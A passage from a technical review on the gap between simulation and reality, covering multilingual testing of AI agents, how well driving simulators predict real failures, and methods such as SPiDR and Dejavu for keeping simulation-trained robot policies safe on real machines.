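| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

Suppose developers test GPT-5 only in English and then release it to users who write half their requests in Chinese. Its success rate would be 86.5% in the test but 79% in use. Granite and Qwen made the fewest errors in English, but each failed on more than 40% of the Chinese requests, so an English test would also have ranked the models wrongly for people who write in Chinese. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

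Liu and colleagues recommend using methods from robotics, especially domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's settings during training. For a software agent, developers could vary the wording and language of requests, add confusing tools, and make some calls time out or return incomplete data. They could also reward the agent for recovering after a failed call. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test these methods on agents. It also leaves open whether larger models would close the gaps without them.

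## Do simulators find the failures that happen in reality?

A simulated test can mislead developers by showing a failure, such as a crash, that would never happen on the road, or by missing one that would. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, calls the first a *false alarm* and the second a *missed failure*, and warns that missed failures create "false confidence" in the system.

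To judge a simulator, developers need to know what share of its failures also happen in reality, and what share of real failures it shows beforehand. One figure can be high while the other is low. Suppose developers run 1,000 traffic scenes in a simulator and then on a test track, with these results:

| | Car fails on the track | Car passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Car fails in simulation | 8 | 2 |
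| Car passes in simulation | 32 | 958 |

The simulator reports ten failures and eight of them happen on the track, so 80% of its failures are real. But the car fails 40 scenes on the track, and the simulator showed only eight of those, or 20%. With $a$ for failures that occur in both, $b$ for false alarms and $c$ for missed failures, the two shares are

$$\frac{a}{a+b}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{a}{a+c}$$

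Some studies report the share of simulated passes that are also passes in reality, which here is 958 out of 990, or about 97%. A high share doesn't show that the simulator misses few failures. The car can handle 960 of the 1,000 scenes, so a simulator that passed every scene without checking anything would still score 96%.

Missed failures are more dangerous than false alarms. A false alarm wastes engineers' time and may make a controller too cautious, but they can investigate it before anyone gets hurt. When the simulator misses a failure, they have nothing to investigate, so the car goes into service with the fault, and a safety critic trained on the simulated runs learns to classify the dangerous state as safe. Missed failures are also much harder to count. Developers have to repeat ten scenes on the track to find the two false alarms in the table, but 990 to find the 32 missed failures.

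### Seven tests on a track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues compared simulated and real tests of a full-sized car. They used laser scans and photographs to build a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test facility in California. In both the simulation and the real facility, the car ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated partway and walked on.

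A search program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a pedestrian directly ahead had to have their centre within 0.4 metres of the bumper for the run to count as unsafe.

About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose seven tests to repeat on the track, where a motor pulled a dummy across the road.

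| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, as were all similar tests | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator had predicted failure in eight runs, and five of these (62.5%) were unsafe. In one of the five, the car braked, crept forward several times while the dummy hesitated, and then hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs where the simulator had predicted safety, 14 (93.3%) were safe.

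These samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals for the true rates are wide: roughly 24% to 91% for five out of eight, and about 68% to 99.8% for 14 out of 15. Even these ranges are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the runs were independent. The eight runs repeated only two tests, which used the same intersection and pedestrian movement.

The one failure that the simulator missed was a near miss on the track, where the car passed 1.94 metres from the pedestrian. In simulation, it had never come closer than 5.85 metres. Two more track runs of the same test gave 5.73 and 6.36 metres, so the simulator predicted the usual outcome well but did not predict the near miss.

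Five of the six unsafe track runs came from tests that had failed in simulation. The researchers deliberately chose a large share of failing tests, so simulation wouldn't necessarily find five out of six real failures. Some rough arithmetic corrects for that choice. About 26 of the 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. If five in eight of those would also fail on the track, along with one in 15 of the other 1,268, there would be about 101 real failures, and simulation would have found only about 16 of them (16%).

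That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because 10 of the 15 runs, including the near miss, came from tests similar to unsafe ones. But when nearly every simulated test passes, wrong passes can outnumber the failures the simulator reports, even if only a small share of passes are wrong.

A failure can also recur for a different reason. Fremont and colleagues replayed the track recordings to find out what had gone wrong. Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second before the collision. In another unsafe run of the same test, it detected the dummy but switched back and forth between yielding and going ahead. In a third case, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Fixing only the fault seen in one run would have left the others in place.

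Some of the mismatch came from the test equipment, which couldn't start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so a person started it by hand after a countdown. To remove this source of error, the researchers simulated four of the track runs again, five times each, using the actual timings. They measured the largest deviation between two drives, counting a metre or a second as one unit. The simulated drives differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 units and from each other by about 1 to 4. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope accurately.

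Fremont and colleagues conclude that the simulator was good enough for choosing track tests but not for deriving guarantees about the real car. Choosing tests well is still valuable, because about eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day to complete around 25 runs.

### A small car and its digital copy

Researchers can let a toy-sized car fail in reality many more times than a full-sized one. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a 1:16 scale car on an eleven-metre indoor track and a simulated copy of both. Three neural networks of different designs had to keep the car on the track using its camera. Each network drove one lap in simulation and one in reality for each of 107 changes to the camera images, giving 321 pairs of laps to compare.

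Most of the changes imitated ordinary faults, such as blur, fog, noise or poor light. The others were *adversarial attacks*, small patterns calculated to make a network steer the wrong way. A run counted as a failure if the car left the track, even if it later returned.

| Change to the images | Set-ups | Failed in simulation | Failed on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faults | 285 | 197 | 206 |
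| Adversarial attacks | 36 | 32 | 22 |

The simulator overstated the danger from attacks. Every attack that made the real car fail also caused a failure in simulation, but in ten of the 32 simulated failures, the real car did not fail under the same attack. Stocco and colleagues suggest that attacks work better on the simulator's clean images, whose pixels are more predictable, and that noise in real images weakens the attacks.

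With ordinary faults, failures were slightly more common on the real car and usually more severe. Of 86 set-ups that passed in simulation, 25 (about 29%) failed in reality. But the real car failed in 228 set-ups altogether, so the simulator missed only about one real failure in nine. It caught most of them because the tests were so harsh that the car usually failed both in simulation and in reality. In ordinary driving, where failures are rare, a simulator with the same share of wrong passes would miss most real failures.

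Stocco and colleagues also measured how uncertain each network was during its simulated lap, by switching off random parts of it and checking how much its steering changed. Repeating only the more uncertain half of the 86 passes on the real car would have revealed 21 of the 25 missed failures. They set the dividing line using the same 86 runs, so the method might do less well on new tests.

The comparison is also limited because the networks that drove the simulated car learned from simulated images, while those that drove the real car learned from real ones. Each pair had the same design, but some of the differences in failures may come from the training data rather than the simulator.

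### Wrong pictures or wrong movement

A simulator can be wrong about what a car's sensors detect or about how the car moves. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated these errors by replacing parts of a simulation with real ones. They again used a small car and compared four ways of testing it:

- *Simulation*: the car, its sensors and the obstacles are all simulated.
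- *Vehicle-in-the-loop*: a real car drives around a room, but its driving program receives simulated sensor data.
- *Mixed reality*: a real car uses its real sensors, and a program inserts simulated obstacles into their data.
- *Real driving*: everything is physical, including the obstacles.

One driving program was a neural network trained on real recordings to steer from camera images. The other used lidar to locate obstacles and planned a path around them. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

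| Driving program and course | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
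| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

None of the failures in simulation matched a failure in reality. All five simulated failures occurred with the camera program on the hard course, where the real car never failed. The real car failed seven times, always in conditions where the simulated car passed every time.

The main cause was the sensor data. The simulated car also moved incorrectly, for example by travelling 30% too far for the same throttle. Putting a real car in the loop nearly eliminated these movement errors, but the camera program still failed all five runs on the hard course because the simulated images looked so different from its training images. In the unfamiliar room, the images caused the opposite error. The real background made the network perform worse, while the simulator's plainer images probably hid the change.

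For the lidar program, the researchers bypassed the sensors and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs on the hard course, so its four earlier failures had come from faulty detection. The simulator had not reproduced those faults because it supplied nearly ideal lidar data.

Mixed reality matched the number of real failures in every row, and the lidar program's collisions occurred at the same place on the course. An obstacle that exists only in a car's sensor data can't damage the car, so developers could use mixed reality to record collisions with real sensors and real movement. The method needs a real car, a room and a tracking system, and it runs no faster than real time. The simulator's images were not fully photorealistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect industrial simulators and full-sized cars to have similar problems, though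 to a different degree.

### When identical runs end differently

The lidar program failed four of its eight real runs on the hard course, even though nobody had changed the course between them. With a test like this, comparing one simulated run with one real run says little about the simulator. Suppose a simulator is perfect, so that a test fails with the same probability $p$ in simulation and in reality. A single run of each will give the same verdict with probability

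$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

which is only 50% when $p$ is one half.

When failures are rarer, the two verdicts agree more often, mainly because both runs pass. If a test fails one time in ten, a developer who sees the failure in simulation and repeats the test once on a track has a 90% chance of seeing the real car pass. The developer might then dismiss a real hazard as a false alarm. A fair comparison needs enough repetitions to estimate the failure rate both in simulation and on the track.

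Simulators can also give different results when the same test is repeated. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) cites earlier work by Amini and colleagues on simulated driving tests, in which up to 74% of tests in some set-ups passed on one run and failed on an identical one. This can happen because tiny rounding differences build up over a simulated drive, or because the order in which a computer handles simultaneous tasks changes from run to run.

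Valle and colleagues studied three systems whose results vary for different reasons. The first is an industrial program that assigns lifts to passengers using a partly random search. The second is a small wheeled robot, whose simulator and communication software introduce small timing differences. The third is a robot arm controlled by GR00T N1.7, an AI model that generates each movement from random noise.

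Valle and colleagues wanted to shorten long failing tests so that engineers could find the cause. The standard method, *delta debugging*, removes part of a test, runs what is left and keeps the shorter test if it still fails. This works badly when results vary between runs, because a test may pass once by chance. They therefore ran each test 30 times and compared how often it failed and what kind of failure occurred. Their faster version of the method tries several cuts with single runs and does the full check later, going back to an earlier form of the test if that check fails.

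Shortening the tests also made failures easier to reproduce. For the lift program, the shortened tests reproduced the original failure more often than the full tests did. For the wheeled robot, tests shortened by the faster version reproduced the failure in a median of 100% of runs on two circuits and more than 80% on the third. Valle and colleagues attribute this to removing steps that added random variation but were unrelated to the cause. All these runs were simulated, but a short test that fails reliably is also a better choice for an expensive track run.

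Developers should be careful about keeping only the failures that recur reliably. The walking robot from the ledge example has a one-in-ten chance of slipping and falling on each crossing, which is a serious hazard. If developers kept a failure only when it recurred in five runs out of five, they would keep this one in about one of every 100,000 sets of five runs.

### Checking one simulator against another

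Real tests are expensive, so some researchers use a second simulator to filter out false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) searched for roads on which lane-keeping programs would leave their lane, using three simulators with different physics or graphics. A failure counted as valid only if it also occurred in all five repetitions in the simulators not used for the search.

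When the search used one simulator, 47% of the failures the researchers checked were valid. Their method, MultiSim, runs every road in two simulators at once and favours roads on which both show a similar failure. The third simulator reproduced 70% of the failures MultiSim found, and 65% of those found by an older method that searches with each simulator separately and then swaps the results.

Part of the improvement comes from how the failures were checked. A failure found with a single simulator had to recur in two others, while MultiSim's failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more. The best pair of simulators also depended on the program being tested. One pair reached 99% and 98% for two programs but only 25% for the third.

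More importantly, Sorokin and colleagues made no comparison with a real car. They assumed that a failure seen in all three simulators reflects a genuine fault in the driving program. That is reasonable if the simulators make different mistakes, but they can share one. For example, if all three supplied perfect lidar data, the lidar program would wrongly appear safe on the hard course in each of them. Lambertenghi and colleagues also warn in their review that agreement between simulators doesn't establish agreement with reality.

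Filtering out failures that the simulators disagree on can increase the number of real failures missed. If only one of three simulators models black ice, a skid caused by the ice will appear only in that simulator, and the filter will discard it as a quirk. Developers can use agreement to decide which failures to investigate first, but disagreement alone is a poor reason to discard one.

To save computing time, *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) predicts when a simple simulator will give the same verdict as a detailed one. The simple simulator gives the driving program the exact positions of nearby objects and uses simple equations of motion. The detailed one simulates the sensors and the physics, and took 1.8 to 4 times as long in the experiments. SimFusion runs a sample of scenes in both, then trains a classifier to predict whether they will agree on a new scene. If the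 predicted chance of agreement is high enough, it runs the scene in the simple simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one.

If a failure appears only in the less detailed simulator, the search wastes time on similar scenes, and if it would appear only in the detailed one, the search misses it. Sorokin and colleagues consider the missed failure more serious, so they send doubtful scenes to the detailed simulator. However, they choose the threshold with the Youden index, a standard formula that weights the classifier's two error rates equally. Developers who care more about missed failures could require a higher probability of agreement between the simulators and run the detailed one more often.

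In three driving scenarios, SimFusion found an average of 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator. The researchers counted only failures confirmed in the detailed simulator. Choosing between the simulators at random worked less well, so the gain came from predicting when they would agree. But the study used the detailed simulator in place of reality, so SimFusion can't find real failures that this simulator can't reproduce.

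In the October 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 55 of the 235 studies (23%) checked their results against a reference in which the scene, the sensing and the control of the car were all real. Fifty of these included physical experiments, and the other five used recorded data. Only eight of the 235 reported how often a system passed or failed its tests or how often a human had to take over.

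Many of the others measure something easier, such as how closely a simulated image resembles a real one. As with world models, a close resemblance doesn't show that the car will make the same decisions. The review recommends running the same tests in simulation and in reality and publishing all four counts, as in the table of 1,000 scenes above. It recommends doing this separately for routine scenes and for those close to the limit.

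### Failures on public roads

Researchers choose the scenes for a track test, so they can miss hazards they didn't think of. Cars in public service encounter such hazards anyway. Waymo's driverless taxis have the largest published record among the systems discussed here, including several failures added in 2026.

On 11 November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that the company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Waymo's recalls in 2026 also concerned flooded roads and construction zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops,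 November 2026) reported that one of two recalls had no fix yet.

These incidents show that Waymo's testing as a whole did not prevent the failures, but they don't show what its simulators had predicted. Perhaps nobody had simulated a closure like that one, in which case more varied scenes would help. Perhaps Waymo had simulated it and the car had passed, which would be a missed failure in the strict sense, and a more accurate simulator would help. Or the simulator may have shown the problem and the engineers may have misjudged how serious it was or failed to fix it, in which case neither change would help.

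Waymo could test whether its simulator reproduces these failures by rebuilding each scene from the car's recordings and running the software and simulator versions in use that day. If the simulated car enters the closure, the simulator was good enough, and the company needs to check whether anyone had run such a scene. If the car stops, the simulator is inaccurate in some way that matters. The Waymo World Model's example videos include a flooded cul-de-sac, but that doesn't show that the company used such scenes to train or test its cars.

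Fortune also reports that, in Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, these cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance.

The record and the recalls are consistent because they measure different things. A car that drives into a closed construction zone without hurting anyone does not add to the number of injury crashes. The analysis also ends more than four months before the freeway ban.

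An average can also hide a weakness in rare situations. As an invented example, suppose that one of the 100 human crashes happens in a construction zone, compared with five of Waymo's 18. Waymo's cars would still have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, but five times as many in construction zones. Developers therefore can't learn from a good overall rate which hazards their simulator has missed.

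Even 270 million miles is a short distance for measuring death rates. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive roughly that far without a single death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough to compare meaningfully at this mileage, and an 82% reduction is far too large to explain by chance at anything like ordinary injury rates.

The crash rate measures how safe the cars are, but not how much of that safety came from simulation, track tests or road experience. A simulator that missed half of all real failures could still have helped to achieve that rate if it showed the common ones. To measure what the simulator misses, developers need to rerun each real incident in simulation, including those in which nobody was hurt.

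## How can a policy trained in simulation be kept safe on the real system?

In the paired tests with small and full-sized cars, every simulator missed some real failures, so developers can't assume a policy is as safe on the real machine as in simulation. They can allow for the simulator's errors during training, or check the finished policy against real data before it takes control.

The ledge example shows how a wrong number leads to a wrong decision. In the simulator, the robot slips on one crossing in ten, so the safety critic gives the step along the edge a risk of 0.09. Suppose the real platform is dusty and the robot slips on 30% of crossings. The true risk is then

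$$Q=0.9\times(0.3\times 1+0.7\times 0)=0.27$$

With a threshold of 0.15, the policy takes a step it should have rejected. The cost limit fails in the same way. Choosing between the two routes by coin toss had an expected cost of 0.05 in the simulator, exactly at the limit, but the expected cost on the real system is 0.15.

Training can make the problem worse because it rewards any shortcut that works in the simulator. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) starts with a policy that had learned in the real world to go around some barriers, slowly and not always accurately. Further training in simulation, without restrictions, produced a policy that headed straight for the goal, which worked in the simulator but failed in reality.

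### Training across many simulators

The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's settings during training. Developers can vary what the robot sees, such as lighting, textures and backgrounds. They can also vary how things move by changing masses, joint friction and contact forces, as *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) explains. They may not know how much friction the real floor has, but a policy that copes with everything from ice to rubber will probably cope with it.

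Training in randomised simulations has worked well for teaching skills. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, describes a real quadrotor that flew with a policy trained only in such simulations, and a robot hand that learned to handle a physical Rubik's Cube. For the cube, the training program widened the range of simulator settings as the policy improved. Another method, SimOpt, adjusts the mix of simulators until simulated runs match real ones.

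Safety is harder because training averages the cost over the simulators, so a policy can meet the cost limit in training and exceed it on the real system, even when one of the simulators is accurate. Suppose the developers of the walking robot use three simulators, in which it slips on 5%, 10% and 30% of crossings, and set the cost limit at 0.15. The average cost of the short route is exactly 0.15, so training allows it. If the third simulator is the accurate one, the real cost is 0.30, twice the limit.

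The developers could instead train the policy for the simulator in which it does worst, so the robot would avoid the edge. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes one method that concentrates training on the simulators with the worst results and another that trains an opponent to push the robot off balance. The drawback is excessive caution. If the developers add a simulator in which the robot always slips, it will avoid the edge even if the real edge is firm. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) criticises worst-case methods for this, and notes that ordinary domain randomisation offers no explicit safety guarantee.

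A policy can be unsafe on the real system even if it meets the cost limit in every simulator, not just on average. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case where this happens although every simulator is only slightly wrong. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions that may lead to a state with both a high reward and a high cost. In every simulator, the first action leads there 55% of the time and the second 50%. The cost limit allows 55%, so training picks the first action, which earns more. In reality the chances are 60% and 55%, so only the second action is safe. Because all the simulators underestimate both chances, no way of mixing them gives a safe policy.

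### Adding a penalty for disagreement

As and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the real cost can be. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,D_\xi(s,a)\right]$$

The first term on the right is the policy's average cost in the simulators, where $\xi$ is one version of the simulator. The second term allows for the reality gap. $D_\xi(s,a)$ measures how far the simulator's predicted outcomes would have to move to match the real ones, $L$ is how quickly the future cost can change between nearby states, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The inner average is over the states and actions visited by the policy in the simulator, with more weight on earlier steps.

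The ledge example fits this formula exactly. Let the distance between the far side of the edge and the bottom of the drop be 1. The simulator predicts 10 falls in 100 crossings, but 30 actually happen, so 20 outcomes in 100 have to move from the far side to the bottom, and $D$ is 0.2. The future cost changes from 0 to 1 over that distance, so $L$ is 1. The simulator is wrong only at the first step, and that step's weight in the discounted average, $1-\gamma$, cancels the denominator. The correction is $0.9\times 1\times 0.2=0.18$. Adding it to the simulated risk of 0.09 gives the true risk, 0.27.

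The developers could calculate this only because the example supplies the real slipping rate. In practice, they don't know $D$. SPiDR (short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization") replaces it with something they can measure, the disagreement among simulators:

$$v(s,a)=\sum_{j}\operatorname{Var}\big(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}\big)$$

Here $s_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th component of the next state in simulator $i$, such as a position or a speed. Suppose three simulators predict that the robot's next step will leave it 4, 10 and 16 centimetres from the drop. The mean is 10 and the variance is 24. If all three predicted 10 centimetres, the variance would be zero.

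The program adds this disagreement to the cost of each step:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a)$$

The policy acts in one simulator, and at every step several others predict what would happen next from the same state and action. Steps on which the simulators disagree get an extra cost, scaled by a weight $\lambda$. For example, with a $\lambda$ of 0.01, one such step has an extra cost of 0.24, although the robot didn't fall in any of the simulators. Training then proceeds as usual, with the same cost limit. In three simulated tasks, eight extra simulators were enough to keep the cost within the limit, and using up to 32 added little to the training time.

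The penalty is largest in states where small differences have the most effect. On the pole-balancing task, the simulators' predictions differed most when the pole was nearly upright, where a slight push can tip it either way, and differed more for strong pushes than for weak ones. A policy that avoids such states will usually have more room for error.

As and colleagues also prove that a policy that meets the limit with the penalty included will meet it in reality, provided the penalty is at least as large as the true gap requires. Disagreement among simulators is only an estimate of that gap, so the guarantee depends on how good the estimate is.

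### A race car and a four-legged robot

The first real test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving its arena. Faster collisions incurred a higher cost. The second used a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands to walk and turn. The robot incurred a cost whenever a joint entered the outermost part of its range, because the legs could then hit each other and make the robot fall. The researchers trained every policy in simulation, then ran five real trials with the car and ten with the robot.

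On both machines, policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality. Policies trained with SPiDR stayed within the limit in both settings. The car also did its task better with SPiDR, because the ordinary policy drove too fast and often overshot the goal. The walking robot performed about equally well with either method, and with SPiDR it completed every trial without falling.

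The samples are small, and ten trials without a fall are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a fall rate as high as one in four. The repeated difference between the two methods is stronger evidence than either safety record alone. That difference also appeared when As and colleagues trained the walking robot with another learning algorithm.

The developers also need real trials to choose the penalty's weight. As and colleagues recommend starting with a weight that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost, then testing the policy on the real machine and lowering the weight until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first trial is safe only if the initial weight is high enough, which the developers have to judge from what they know about the simulator's accuracy.

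A simpler precaution is to set a stricter cost limit in simulation than in reality. On the race car, this reduced the real cost but not by enough, even when the simulated limit was zero. The training algorithm had difficulty finding a policy with no cost. A stricter limit also imposes the same caution in every state, including those where the simulator is accurate.

Fixed margins may be enough when the errors are small and easy to measure. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) trained a drone's policy in one simulator and moved it to a more detailed one. The average deepest intrusion into an obstacle's safety zone rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres. The paper suggests enlarging the obstacles to match during training. A real drone then flew 10 of the 100 test routes without intruding on any obstacle.

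*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports the largest real test among these robots, using a wheeled Clearpath Jackal. The training method limited the average penalty over the worst outcomes instead of over all outcomes. The robot reached its goal in 98.3% of simulated trials but only 90.0% of 500 real ones, while its safety rate barely changed, at 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% in reality. A cautious policy can therefore reach its goal less often on the real machine without becoming less safe. However, the laboratory had the same layout as the simulation, so the trials tested the policy against sensor noise and delays but not unfamiliar surroundings.

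### When every simulator leaves out the same thing

Suppose the edge of the real platform crumbles under the robot's weight, but all the simulators model it as solid. They can differ in friction, mass and motor strength and still all predict that the edge will hold. Their predictions then barely differ at the edge, so the penalty is close to zero where the robot will fall. Adding more simulators that also model the edge as solid won't raise the penalty.

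The mathematics of SPiDR excludes this case by assumption. As and colleagues show that, with high probability, disagreement limits the reality gap as follows:

$$\max_{\xi} D_\xi(s,a)\ \le\ A\,v(s,a)+B\,\varepsilon+r_n$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are constants, and the remainder $r_n$ shrinks as the number of simulators $n$ grows, but the term with $\varepsilon$ does not. $\varepsilon$ represents how far reality may be from the whole collection of simulators. The proof assumes that $\varepsilon$ is small and that the simulators' predictions vary by at least some minimum amount in every state. Developers can't confirm from simulation alone that $\varepsilon$ is small, because an effect missing from the simulators doesn't appear in simulated data.

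SPiDR did keep a simulated race car within its cost limit when the training equations ignored the forces between the tyres and the ground. As and colleagues tested the car in a simulator that included these forces, and no other method they compared stayed within the limit. Ordinary randomisation still failed on this car when they widened the range of throttle settings from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

The likely reason is that the tyre forces mattered in the same conditions in which the simulators disagreed. Tyre forces matter most at high speed, so a car that slows down because of uncertainty about its throttle also skids less. Walking slowly doesn't give the same protection on a crumbling edge, because it doesn't make the edge stronger.

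### Testing a new policy on an old one's records

Running a policy on the real machine would reveal effects that every simulator leaves out. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to calculate a confidence interval for a policy's real performance from a few real runs and many simulated ones. But the real runs still use a policy whose safety is in doubt.

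*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) avoids that step when an older, safe policy is already in service. Its method, Dejavu, trains a new policy in simulation and estimates its cost on the real system from the old policy's runs there. The new policy takes over only if it passes a test based on this estimate. A bad simulator may produce many policies that fail, but it can't make an unsafe policy more likely to pass, because the test uses only real data.

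The estimate relies on importance sampling. In the tyre example, the weights corrected for how often a hazard appeared. Here they correct for how often each policy would choose the recorded actions. The weight of a run up to step $t$ is

$$\rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

Suppose the walking robot makes two choices, first whether to use the edge and then whether to cross it quickly or slowly. The old policy uses the edge in 20% of runs and crosses quickly in half of those. The new policy would use the edge in 60% of runs but cross quickly in only a quarter of them. For a run in which the robot crossed the edge quickly, the weight is

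$$\frac{0.6}{0.2}\times\frac{0.25}{0.5}=3\times 0.5=1.5$$

The table shows 1,000 real runs by the old policy, in which 30% of quick crossings and 10% of slow ones ended in a fall.

| What the robot did | Runs | Falls | Weight | Weighted falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the edge quickly | 100 | 30 | 1.5 | 45 |
| Crossed the edge slowly | 100 | 10 | 4.5 | 45 |
| Took the long route | 800 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

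The weighted falls add up to 90, so the new policy would fall in about 9% of runs. This is above the cost limit of 0.05, so the policy fails the test. If the simulator's slipping rates were only a third of the real ones, the same policy would have had a simulated cost of 0.03 and looked safe. The developers find the mistake before running the new policy on the real system.

The old policy still fell 40 times while collecting the data. It counts as safe because its average cost, 0.04, is below the limit. It must also sometimes take the actions the new policy would take. If it had never used the edge, there would be no records of the edge to reweight.

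Long runs cause a further problem because a weight is the product of one ratio per step. After hundreds of steps it can become enormous, and a few runs can dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess therefore cap the weight, at about 2.72 in their experiments. In the ledge example, this would reduce the weight from 4.5 to 2.72 and the estimated cost from 0.09 to 0.072. A cap can only lower the estimate, so any error it introduces makes the new policy look safer than it is.

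Training in simulation penalises the new policy for departing from the old one, to keep the weights close to 1. Each new policy therefore tends to differ only modestly from the last, and large improvements take several rounds.

### A test that developers can check at any time

The estimate might be low by chance, so Dejavu needs an upper bound on the true cost. An ordinary 95% confidence bound is valid only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. If developers recalculate it after every batch and stop as soon as the policy passes, they are more likely to accept an unsafe policy by chance.

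Tangri and Calliess use a bound that remains valid however often they check it. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the average cost is at least $m$. The bettor starts with capital $K_0=1$, and after each run the capital changes to

$$K_n=K_{n-1}\big(1+b_n(m-Y_n)\big)$$

where $Y_n$ is the run's weighted cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $b_n$ is the size of the bet, chosen before the run's result is known. Runs that cost less than $m$ increase the capital. If the true average cost is $m$ or more, the bets make no profit on average, and the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. A bettor who does reach it has strong evidence that the true cost is below $m$.

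For example, let $m$ be 0.2, the bet 0.5 and $\alpha$ 5%, so the capital has to reach 20. A run without any cost multiplies the capital by 1.1, and a run with the maximum cost multiplies it by 0.6. After 32 runs without a cost, the capital passes 20 and the test can stop. One run with the maximum cost delays this until the 38th run. The developers may look at the capital after every run, because the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 by luck is at most 5%.

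The real test sets $m$ to the cost limit, after allowing for costs that might occur after the recorded runs end. An unsafe policy is unlikely to pass however much data the developers collect. A safe policy whose cost is close to the limit needs a lot of data to pass. When random variation between runs is the main obstacle, halving the distance between the policy's cost and the limit roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. A poor simulator therefore makes the method require more runs, since policies trained in it tend to end up closer to the real limit or beyond it.

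### One error budget for all future tests

A system in service may get many updates, and testing each one carries some risk of approving an unsafe policy. If each of 20 independent tests had a 5% chance of such a mistake, the chance of at least one would be 64%. Dejavu sets the total risk for all future tests in advance and divides it among them.

In the experiments, the total was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the possibility that the first policy was unsafe. The program sets aside half of the 7.5% for candidates to replace the first policy, a sixth for candidates to replace its successor, then a twelfth, a twentieth and so on. These fractions never add up to more than 1, however long the series continues. Each share has to cover every candidate the developers try until one passes.

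With this split alone, later tests would have tiny shares of the budget and need ever more data. Dejavu therefore gives the share of any test that approves a policy to the next test. If the approved policy is safe, no mistake has used up that share, so it is still available. If the policy is unsafe, the mistake has already happened and is already included in the budget. When every candidate passes, the share per test settles at about 65% of the total budget instead of shrinking to zero.

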